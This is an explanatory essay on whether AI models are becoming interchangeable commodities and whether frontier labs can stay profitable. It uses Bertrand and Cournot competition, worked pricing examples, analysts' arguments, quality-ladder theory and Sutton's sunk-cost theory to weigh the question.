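# Will AI models become commodities, and can the leading labs stay profitable if they do?

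## What a commodity is and how AI labs earn their money

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on AI models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, images and other data. They can answer questions, write software and do office work. Frontier labs are the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. In December 2026 they are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their closest American rivals are Meta and xAI. The frontier labs mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service or a licensed partner.

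Other developers publish open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and once they are published, anyone can download the model and run it. The main open-weight developers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba (which keeps some of its strongest models closed) and Z.ai. Customers can therefore choose among several capable models, including some that are free to copy. Investors and analysts disagree about whether the frontier labs can keep charging customers more than it costs to serve them, and much of the dispute is about what "commodity" means.

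### Why identical goods sell at cost

A commodity is a good that buyers consider the same no matter who sells it, so they choose a seller by price. Wheat of a given grade is the usual example. In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand analyzed how firms selling such a good compete by setting prices, which economists call Bertrand competition.

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell an identical AI model. Labs bill for the use of a model by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Each company spends $2 to produce a batch of a million tokens. That $2 is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Over the life of the model, buyers want 1,000 batches and will pay up to $10 for each.

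| Prices | A earns above marginal cost | B earns above marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| A charges $10, B charges $9 | $0 | $7,000 |
| Both charge $5 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Both charge $2 | $0 | $0 |

At $10, each company sells 500 batches and earns $8 on each. But B can nearly double its earnings by cutting its price to $9 and taking every customer, and A then has the same reason to go below $9. If c is the marginal cost and D is the number of batches buyers want, the seller with the lower price p earns (p − c) × D and the other earns nothing. If their prices are equal, each earns half of (p − c) × D. As long as p is above c, either seller can earn more by slightly undercutting the other. The price stops falling at $2, because a seller who went lower would lose money on every batch and one who went higher would sell nothing. Two sellers are enough to produce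 this outcome. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because in most real markets two sellers do not drive each other's profit to zero.

This is because the result depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must consider the goods equally good. If they think A's answers are worth $3 more per batch than B's, A can charge almost $5 while B charges $2 and still keep its customers. Switching must also be free, and buyers must see both prices. If moving to B costs a customer the equivalent of $1 a batch in staff time and risk, A can charge that customer almost $3.

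Bertrand's result also requires each seller to have enough spare capacity to serve the whole market. Suppose A's computers can produce only 600 batches. With both prices at $2, B can raise its price to $10 and still sell 400 batches, because A has sold out, and B earns a profit of $3,200. The economist Francis Edgeworth showed that under such limits prices may never settle and may move in cycles. Where firms have to commit to capacity long before they sell, an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot often fits better. In his model, firms choose quantities, and a small number of them can earn a margin that shrinks as more firms enter. Labs book computing capacity years ahead, so this model may apply to them. Finally, Bertrand assumes that sellers set their prices once. Sellers who compete every month may avoid cutting prices because they expect their rival to respond.

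The closest thing in AI to Bertrand's market is the business of running open-weight models for customers. Several hosting companies can offer the same model, and customers can switch between them with little effort. None of these companies had to pay to train the model.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI has the widest mix of income among the labs that sell mainly AI. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. An API lets other software send requests to a model, and the lab usually bills those requests by the token. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), citing a January post by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gives much the same list but says that commerce, as well as advertising, supports the free tier.

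These sources of income expose a lab to competition in different ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the lab bears the risk of heavy use. If the fee is $20 and serving a million tokens costs $2, the lab loses money on anyone who uses more than ten million tokens in a month. Customers who pay by the token bear that risk themselves, but they see the price of every request and can compare it with a rival's. Anthropic depends heavily on customers who pay by usage. They provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned sale of shares.

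Labs also sell through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and offer the labs' models to their own business customers for a share of the sales. This relationship is awkward for Anthropic because, as Kedrosky points out, Amazon, Microsoft and Google take a cut of its sales, lease it computing capacity and sell competing services.

Advertising is the newest source of revenue. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* describes them as a way to help cover the company's AI costs. Advertisers pay for users' attention instead of users paying for tokens, and a rival cannot win that attention just by offering a cheaper API.

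AI labs are moving into agents and multimodal models, which means selling finished pieces of work and new kinds of media in addition to written answers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot gives one answer at a time. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent loads the task and what it has stored in memory, generates tokens to plan, takes an action such as calling a tool, reads the result and repeats. Each pass through the loop consumes tokens. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, and the paper attributes the surge to agents. A multimodal model takes in or produces images, audio or video as well as text.

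Agents can increase how much a lab earns from each user. A traditional software company's revenue is its number of customers times the seats per customer times the price per seat. A lab that charges by use has no such limit on revenue per seat. Hobart (2026) reports in *Understanding Anthropic* that business users at the 95th percentile of spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend about twenty times as much per month as business users who don't use it. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, says Claude Code is the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

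Tokens from different models are not the same good, which makes it harder to call them a commodity. According to He and colleagues, a small model can make up for its size by generating many more tokens of reasoning, while a large one may reach the same answer with few. If a small model costs $1 per million tokens and uses eight million on a task, the task costs $8. If a large model costs $5 per million and uses one million, the same task costs $5. Buyers therefore have to compare prices per task rather than per token.

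### What the money goes on

A lab's main costs are training, serving, research and staff. Training means running enormous computations over data to set the model's parameters. It is a fixed cost, because it does not depend on how many requests the model later answers. Serving means running the trained model to answer requests. It is a variable cost, because each additional token uses chip time and electricity. Research and most of the payroll are also fixed costs, because they do not rise when a customer sends another request.

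Varian (1998), in *The Information Economy*, described the same pattern of high fixed cost and low incremental cost in other information goods. Telephone directories on CD-ROM show how far the price of such goods can fall. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 a disk for its New York directory. Two newcomers, ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance, used workers in China at $3.50 a day to compile their own directories, which first sold for about $200. Competition then forced the price down to marginal cost. An important difference is that serving an AI model costs a significant amount, unlike copying a disk, which costs almost nothing.

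Fixed costs make Bertrand's result especially threatening. If A and B in the example each spend $3,000 on training and share the market, they must both charge $8 a batch to recover it, four times the marginal cost. But at $8 each firm still gains by undercutting the other, because the training money is already spent. If competition pushes the price down to $2, both lose the full $3,000. A company that foresaw this would never have trained the model, so a market with large fixed costs and identical goods cannot stay that way for long. Either one firm comes to dominate or the surviving firms find a way to make their products different.

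Training is a fixed cost, but labs pay it repeatedly. By Kedrosky's account, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. A lab in that position has to earn back the cost of training each model quickly, and then pay to train the next one.

Which costs are fixed and which are variable also depends on how a lab buys its computing power, or compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Kedrosky adds that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its compute leases. While a lab has idle chips under such a contract, one more token costs it very little. Once those chips are fully used, it has to find more compute at short notice, and Anthropic told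 investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. The floor under prices could therefore drop a long way if the industry had more chips than its customers needed.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A lab that sells $100 of tokens and spends $40 serving them has a gross margin of 60%, whatever it spent on training. Outsiders often cannot calculate gross margin from published accounts. For instance, the research firm Sacra warns that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense includes costs beyond answering customers' requests.

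### Three claims that people run together

In May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans told a London conference that models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini had become "commodities", and that the labs had no "moat" except access to capital. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's phrase, is a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from rivals. *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Evans started from the number of comparable models, then described models as cheap, undifferentiated infrastructure, and concluded that labs had no defence. His argument contains three claims. The first, convergence, is that rival models reach similar levels of ability. The second, cost pricing, is that the price of using a model falls towards the cost of serving it. The third is that labs earn no lasting profit, meaning that over the years their income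 does not exceed their total spending, including training.

Two labs whose models get the same test scores can both charge well above cost if customers find it expensive to switch, or if neither lab has enough chips to serve the other's customers. Anthropic, at least, seems to have had little spare capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought expensive short-term compute.

Cost pricing is also hard to observe, because a lab can cut its prices without reducing its margin. If it lowers its price from $10 to $2.50 while its serving cost drops from $4 to $1, its gross margin stays at 60%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to "aggressive price cuts", and Anthropic put the effect of its own price reductions and contract discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Those facts alone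 don't show whether either lab's gross margin has narrowed.

Even if models converge and prices fall to cost, labs can still make money, most simply by having lower costs than their rivals. If A learns to serve a batch for $1 while B still spends $2, A can charge $1.99, take the whole market of 1,000 batches and earn $990. That is too little to cover $3,000 of training. In a market four times the size, A would earn $3,960, which is more than enough, because the cost of training does not grow with the number of customers.

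A lab can profit in a similar way from having some cheap compute. When the industry needs expensive short-term compute to meet demand, the price has to cover the cost of that compute. A lab that gets some of its compute through cheaper long-term contracts keeps the difference on that portion.

A lab can also earn its profit on something other than the model. Free ChatGPT users already pay nothing for tokens, which is below cost, and whether OpenAI gains from them depends on advertisers and on the chance that they later subscribe. Evans also allowed for this possibility, and expected competition to move to the products that companies build on top of models. Hobart reaches a milder conclusion by a different argument, that businesses needing a great deal of capital tend to support several large firms offering roughly the same thing, as cloud computing supports three with double-digit market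 shares. How well that comparison holds depends on whether a model turns out to be as hard to leave as a cloud provider.

A lab can also fail to make a lasting profit even if models don't converge and prices stay above cost. It may have the best model and a healthy gross margin, and still lose money every year because each new model costs more to train than the last one earned. Losses can grow even when sales rise. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the autumn of 2026 while its adjusted losses grew.

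## The view that models will become interchangeable and labs will lose pricing power

People who expect the labs to lose their pricing power usually believe that models will converge, prices will fall to cost, and the labs will make no lasting profit. The argument goes back to the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### The Google memo and the DeepSeek shock

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company (Fortune, 2023). An anonymous person later shared it on a public chat server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) reproduced the text that May for the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and added that they disagreed with it.

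Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, people working with free models were overtaking both. That March, someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Within weeks, outsiders had trained it to follow instructions and shrunk it to run on a laptop. A group at Berkeley spent $100 training a version called Koala and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. People preferred ChatGPT slightly more often, but more than half the time they either preferred Koala or had no preference.

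Much of this work relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to adjust a trained model. Part of a model might be a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, or 16 million. LoRA describes the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, one 4,000 by 4 and the other 4 by 4,000, which leaves only 32,000 numbers to train, 500 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of a typical update at about $100. Updates also stack, so volunteers could keep improving a model without paying to train one from scratch. "We have no secret sauce," he wrote, and he doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

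Sernau was right that models would converge, but he expected it too early. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall that when they first described the market, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead and most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Sernau was less accurate about which developers would catch up. The strongest challengers were companies that trained large models of their own, while a $100 update improves a model that somebody else paid to train.

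On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned step by step and came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. Investors feared that if good models were so cheap to train, labs would need far fewer chips.

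That fear proved wrong, at least for the next two years. Evans writes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that the four biggest cloud companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and announced at least $650 billion for 2026. The $5.6 million figure was also misleading because it left out earlier research, failed experiments and chip purchases. Nolan reports that Evans put the cost of building DeepSeek at around $1.6 billion. It mattered more to the labs, though, that a rival could come close to a leading model within months and then give its own model away.

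### Evans, Bersin, Tunguz and Nadella

Benedict Evans has made the argument most fully. He covered telecoms at an investment bank, then worked as an independent analyst of the mobile industry, and was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2014 to 2020, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). He is now independent again and has a less obvious stake in the outcome than the other three.

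In February 2026 he counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive frontier models, which overtook one another every few weeks. His main point was that "there is no mechanic we know of" for one company to build a lead that others could never match. Windows had such a mechanism, which economists call a network effect. Developers wrote programs for it because it had many users, and those programs attracted more users. But one person's use of ChatGPT does little to make it more valuable to anyone else. People who use an app built on a model also don't usually know which model it is, just as Snapchat's users don't care whose cloud it runs on.

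In July, Evans wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* that nobody could know how the market would settle. But he thought every route to high profits for the labs "requires something to change". The number of competitors might shrink, a network effect might appear, one lab might execute better than the rest, or governments might restrict open-weight models. On the number of competitors, he pointed out that Meta and xAI had both climbed back onto the leaderboards within the previous six months.

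Evans's favourite comparison is with mobile networks. Their data traffic grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years, and the industry now takes in about $1 trillion and invests $200 billion a year. Yet its share prices have stayed flat, because other companies built the profitable services that run on the networks. Evans concedes that analogies like this have no predictive value, so his case rests on the lack of a visible winner-takes-all effect that would protect a leading lab. This is weaker evidence than it first appears. As he notes, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple had to execute better than their rivals before any such effect protected them, so an observer at that stage would not have seen their protection either.

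Josh Bersin, an analyst of the human resources industry, reached a similar conclusion from the buyer's side in *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* He argued in June 2026 that the return on AI comes from a company's own data and applications, and he compared models with the relational databases of the 1990s. He drew on research at more than 200 companies, of which only about 8% were building serious applications with AI. Many of the others bought it as a sort of employee benefit and hoped it would prove useful. Bersin sells an AI product, Galileo, which uses Claude but works with most models, so cheap, interchangeable models would lower his costs.

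In October the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz suggested in *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026) that the change had already happened. He reported that token use had risen 50% since July while prices fell 41%. If both figures describe the same purchases, total spending fell by about 11.5% (1.5 × 0.59 = 0.885). OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%, and frontier models' share of tokens had fallen from 53% in August to the mid-40s.

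This is good evidence that customers were economising, but weaker evidence that equivalent models had become cheaper, because the average price of a token also falls when customers move to smaller models, even if no seller changes its prices. Tunguz, a partner at Theory Ventures, invests in start-ups, and those that build on models benefit when models are cheap.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, treats the labs' power as a danger, whereas Evans doubts that they will have much. In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* (2026), Nadella warned that AI models could absorb their customers' expertise and turn it into a commodity. He feared that every company would cede value to "a few models that eat everything they see", and thought the public would not tolerate it.

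But Nadella's remedy would make models interchangeable. He wants each company to build a "learning loop" from its own work. The company would write private tests of whether a model improves the results that matter to the business, train models on records of its own operations, and keep its knowledge in a store that any model can search. It should then be able to replace a general-purpose model without losing what the system has learned.

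Microsoft would benefit from this. *The State of AI* points out that it sells the tools for building such a loop, and Bersin reports that its own MAI models are meant to cost a tenth as much as frontier ones. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, observes that Microsoft already owns the places where employees work and data sits, but still thinks Nadella is probably right.

### How followers hold down the leader's price

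These writers first argue that methods spread between labs because researchers publish papers and change employers. Sernau told his colleagues at Google that its researchers left for rivals so regularly that the company should assume those rivals knew everything it knew. Evans adds that the labs now use mostly the same science and training data, and get mostly the same results.

Followers also spend less on development than pioneers. The first lab to try a method pays for the failed attempts, while a follower already knows the method works and often has a published description of it. The follower can build on open-weight models, as DeepSeek partly did, or train on a stronger model's outputs. It can then charge less because it has less spending to recover.

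The premiums for quality and for switching in the example of companies A and B add together. The most the leader can charge a customer is therefore p + v + s, where p is the price of the follower's model, v is the extra value that customer gets from the leader's model, and s is the customer's cost of switching. Economists call the follower's model the customer's outside option.

Suppose a hosting company sells an open-weight model for $2 a batch, and the leading lab has a better model that also costs $2 a batch to serve. Customers can switch for free, and each of 100 customers buys one batch. The better model is worth an extra $10 to the 20 who do difficult work and an extra $1 to the other 80. The lab can charge just under $12, keep the 20 and make a profit of about $200, or charge just under $3, keep everyone and make about $100. It therefore chooses the higher price, and the other 80 customers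 buy the open-weight model.

Now suppose the open-weight model improves until only eight customers still gain $10 by using the leader's model instead, and the other 92 gain $1. The leader would earn about $80 at a price of $12 but $100 at $3, so it cuts its price to $3. No customer uses the open-weight model any more, but competition from it has lowered the leader's price by three quarters. A small market share for open-weight models is therefore poor evidence that they have no effect on prices.

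Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe open-weight models as a ceiling on prices in this sense. In May 2026 the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus cost more than twenty times as much, so the ceiling was still high for its buyers. Anyone predicting lower prices has to show that v and s are small or shrinking.

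Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that a request to a model sends tokens out and gets tokens back, so a customer can change suppliers just by changing a configuration. They also argue that most organisations don't lack intelligence. They imagine a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. Existing models can already go through the files and flag anomalies, but officials must legally justify every adverse decision and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps only a little with that. They make an exception for programming, where they think a lab might learn enough from its users to stay ahead.

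Programming is a big exception, since Anthropic's growth has come from it. Also, v isn't necessarily small just because followers catch up quickly. O'Grady (2026), in *Open and Closed*, compared scores on six standard tests and concluded that "what is frontier today is table stakes tomorrow". But customers compare the models on sale now. If a follower matches last winter's best model while the leader releases a better one, v need not shrink. It shrinks when progress slows or when customers stop needing the improvement.

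A leader that relies on new releases to keep v high must also keep paying for them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, a rate that makes training almost 14 times as expensive after three years. They compare the labs with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer won the Nobel Prize in 1979, but the company had put its revenue from the scanner back into staying ahead, and it needed a rescue by 1980.

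Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to a model meets the conditions of the Bertrand paradox unusually well. Hundreds of published tests let buyers see that models are similar, the labs have similar costs, and request-routing software makes switching easy. A lab can also serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly. They expect the shortage of computing capacity that now protects prices to be temporary. Unlike Evans, they think the labs will probably escape this price competition by selling products built on their models.

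They also argue that the labs can't make up for thin margins with volume. They calculate that the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years at a net margin of 5%. This calculation is much too pessimistic, because net margin is what remains after a company has deducted depreciation on its equipment. A company that breaks even over the equipment's life has therefore already recovered what it paid. But thin margins would still give investors a poor return.

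### Who would gain

If this view is right, AI could create enormous value and the labs would keep little of it. Customers would get some of the rest by paying less for the same work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of it to go to the labs' suppliers and to the organisations that use models.

Suppliers are in a strong position because there are few of them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate memory. AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite forecasts that their share will reach 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies hold multi-year contracts that a newcomer could not quickly obtain. Even so, a monopoly on something essential has limits. Evans notes that TSMC earned $53 billion in its last full year,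 less than half as much as Apple.

Cloud companies gain because they can rent out computers no matter which model a customer prefers. But they own the equipment, so they would lose heavily if the industry built too much of it. Narayanan and Kapur recall that the capacity of telecom networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the end of the 1990s. Prices collapsed, and investors lost about $2 trillion. Evans thinks the parallel is loose, because the main expense of fibre was digging the trenches, which only had to be done once, whereas more use of AI always requires more chips.

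Companies with their own data and customers are the third group, and Nadella's essay is mostly advice to them. They can buy models from the cheapest supplier and keep charging their own customers for the finished service. The data they would use to adapt a model sits on their own servers, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that corporate contracts usually bar the labs from training on it. Nadella, Bersin and Tunguz all run or invest in businesses that would benefit if models became interchangeable, so their endorsement is weaker evidence than the prices and usage figures they cite.

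### Airlines and databases

Airlines are the standard example of an industry that is essential, sophisticated and not very profitable. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the industry's trade body, estimates that airlines kept 4.2% of revenue as net profit in 2025. IATA (2026) expects only 2.0% in 2026, a bad year because of a war in the Middle East and a 70% rise in jet fuel prices. In 2025 airlines earned a 6.6% return on invested capital, less than the roughly 8.5% that IATA estimates investors could have expected from other businesses of similar risk.

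Relational databases store a company's records in linked tables. Bersin recalls that in the late 1990s Oracle, Sybase, Informix and others competed on technical features, until it no longer mattered which one a customer used. That may be true for a company choosing its first database, but the choice still mattered for Oracle's existing customers. Fortune reported in 2016 that the database was still Oracle's "cash-cow" and that most of the Fortune 500 had run vital operations on it for decades. Free alternatives such as PostgreSQL had existed for most of that time.

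The formula for the price cap explains how Oracle could do this. With a free rival, p is zero, and if the products do the same job, v is close to zero too. But s was very large, because a company's programs used Oracle's own dialect of the query language, and many ran inside the database. To leave, the company had to move its records, rewrite and test those programs, and risk a failure in its accounts or orders.

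Market Realist's *Oracle's Database Cost Is Its Best Defense in Open Source Space* (2015) adds that a customer could consider its database bill small relative to the business the database supported. Zach Nelson, who ran the software company NetSuite, said that Oracle's database cost the company 6% of revenue, "and that's nothing". Nelson was not a typical customer, because Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, was NetSuite's largest shareholder.

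Models sold through an API share features with both industries:

| | Airlines | Relational databases | Models sold through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving more customers | Planes, fuel and crew | Close to zero | Chips and electricity |
| Unsold capacity | Lost when the plane leaves | None to lose | Lost while a chip sits idle |
| What a customer loses by leaving | Loyalty points | Years of programs built around the product | Some tested instructions |
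| How long the product stays competitive | Decades | Decades | Often months |
| Difference between rivals | Small | Small for most uses | Small on easy tasks, larger on hard ones |

A model looks much more like a seat on a plane than like a database in its costs, its idle capacity and how easily customers can leave. Labs are worse off than airlines in one respect. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, points out that an airline can fly the same plane for 20 to 30 years, while a lab must soon replace its model. But each replacement gives a lab the chance to sell something its rivals can't yet match, a chance airlines rarely get. The comparison would fit best if models stopped improving or customers stopped caring about the improvements.

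The comparison with databases depends on what the labs store for their customers. Oracle's product held the records and many of the programs that a business ran on. A lab that only answers requests holds very little of this, so a customer can take its instructions to another lab. An agent that keeps a company's working memory, permissions and procedures inside the lab's own software would be harder to replace. In markets where switching is expensive, according to Commoncog's *When Databases Were a Hot Technology*, vendors first race to sign up new customers, and once growth slows they build or buy add-on products to sell to existing ones. Sellers in such a market may cut prices to win customers they expect to keep, so low prices during the race would not show that the product had become a commodity.

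## The view that labs stay profitable by staying ahead

Some writers agree with the pessimists that any single model soon loses its value, but still expect the labs to do well. They think a lab that keeps releasing the best model can always charge a premium. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, compares the business to a race and thinks critics should ask "who stays ahead" instead of which lab can defend its position.

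Individual models lose value quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the highest band of scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, so performance that cost $10 at the start would cost about $1.80 six months later. In the lowest band, it fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year. A lab that reaches a new level of ability therefore has little time to earn money from it.

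### Open models in perpetual catch-up

Nathan Lambert builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so he has no obvious reason to favor the closed labs. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observed in February that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts people to say the gap between open and closed models has never been smaller. He thought the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine months.

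Lambert says the closed labs keep their customers because their best models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open-weight models catch up on the old ones. He still pays for closed models.

Lambert was surprised that open-weight models had stayed so close, given how much more the American labs spend. He wondered whether the way performance rises with computing power explained it. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a score, a lab that always uses ten times as much as its follower would keep the same lead in points instead of increasing it.

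In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, they write, one lab finishes promising research, trains a model with it and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and copy it. Open-weight models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era. But the leading labs have sped up too, from a release every 120 days in the reasoning era to one every 51 days in the agent era. They still had time to release at least two newer models before an open-weight model matched the first.

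### What a better model is worth

Around 1990 the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and separately Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, described industries in which each new product is one rung higher on a "quality ladder". The firm on the top rung competes with the firm just below it, so it can charge the follower's price plus what the extra quality is worth to the customer. This is the price cap p + v + s from the previous section, with no switching cost.

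Suppose a task is worth $10 if the model succeeds and nothing if it fails. The leader's model succeeds 90% of the time and the follower's 80%, so on average they produce $9 and $8 of value. If the follower charges 20 cents, the customer gains $7.80 on average. The leader can charge up to $1.20 before the customer would do better with the follower, a premium of up to $1 over the follower's price. In general, the largest premium is V × (a − b), where V is the value of the task and a and b are the success rates of the leader and the follower.

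Longer tasks can support larger premiums. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right. The leader's model gets each step right 99% of the time and the follower's 98%, a difference few people would notice in a single answer. The leader's model finishes the whole task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and the follower's with 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Steps in the task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Largest premium on a $10 task |
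|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | $0.10 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | $0.87 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | $2.41 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | $1.16 |

Long tasks are usually also worth more. On a 50-step programming job worth $500, the premium could reach about $120. But for a task of fixed value, the premium in this example peaks at about 70 steps, because beyond that even the leader usually fails.

The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. It also assumes that the customer gets only one try, but the follower's model can try again if the customer can recognise a failed result and the failure does no harm. Each success then costs, on average, the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. On the 50-step task, the leader can then charge at most 1.66 times the follower's price, or 33 cents instead of $2.61. Programming with good automatic tests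 comes close to this case, unless the task is so hard that the follower's model fails every attempt.

The premium is larger when failures do harm. If every failure in the first example costs $20 to clean up, the largest premium rises from $1 to $3. The leader therefore earns the most on long, valuable work where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

Quality-ladder models also assume that customers agree on which product is best. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) argues that a lab without the most capable model can still find buyers at a price above cost, because customers' tastes in models differ. That would make losing the lead less dangerous.

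In the standard versions of the theory, a newcomer usually makes the next improvement, because an incumbent has existing sales that its new product would partly replace. This deters an AI lab less, since it will soon lose those sales to followers anyway. Still, under the theory, today's leader is likely to make the next improvement only if it has some further advantage, such as more money or faster research.

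### Sutton's theory and the number of labs

The cost of competing already keeps most companies out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A growing market normally makes room for more firms even if entry is expensive, but the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why it sometimes doesn't.

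A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back once spent. In some industries, technology sets the cost of entry. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and when demand for salt grows, more plants can cover their costs. In other industries, customers respond to quality or advertising, and firms choose how much to spend on them. Spending more is worthwhile in a bigger market, so the cost of keeping up grows with the market. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost.

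Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on models, divided equally among 20 labs. Each lab takes in $5 billion, so it can't keep spending more than that on quality. Suppose also that a lab could win enough customers to earn $30 billion, before deducting its spending on quality, if it spent three times as much on quality as its rivals. That would cost at most $15 billion, so sooner or later some lab would do it, and the market could not stay divided equally among 20 labs.

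If the market grows to $1 trillion, each lab takes in $50 billion. Spending three times as much as its rivals would cost a lab up to $150 billion and earn it $300 billion, so the incentive to outspend them is as strong as before. In general, if a firm that spends K times as much as each rival earns a fraction f of all customer spending, the market can't support more than K/f equal firms. Here the limit is 3/0.3, or ten firms, regardless of the market's size.

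Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could support many firms in industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but stayed concentrated in industries that advertised heavily.

The limit depends on f, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that f is falling, with each extra dollar of training buying less advantage over open-weight rivals. If f fell to 0.03 in the example, the market could hold 100 labs. Part of the paper's evidence is the reported training cost of DeepSeek R1, which is misleadingly low. The relationship Lambert suspects between computing and performance would be a better reason to expect diminishing returns.

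Some evidence suggests that the market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For the business of running models for customers, the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to a change from two equal-sized firms to five. This is consistent with Sutton's theory, which sets an upper limit on the number of firms but allows the number to grow toward it. Corporate spending is more concentrated. Nicolas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic receive 86% of it, up from 67% a year earlier. A combined share of 86% for two firms implies an index of at least 3,698.

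A market with few firms can still be unprofitable. In the example, ten labs could split the $100 billion equally and each spend its entire $10 billion share on keeping up. Sutton's theory gives a reason to expect few frontier labs, but it also explains how they could compete away their profits through research spending while prices stay high.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) concludes that if progress in hardware stalls, training spending is growing faster than would maximise profit. Its model has only one seller. Real labs also have to outspend one another, so it wouldn't be surprising if they spent more than the amount that maximises profit in this model.

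Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reason similarly, though they don't cite Sutton. They argue that as investment needs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer labs and moves towards natural monopoly, where a single firm can serve everyone at the lowest cost. Growing demand has the opposite effect, and in November 2024 they couldn't tell whether investment needs or demand would grow faster.

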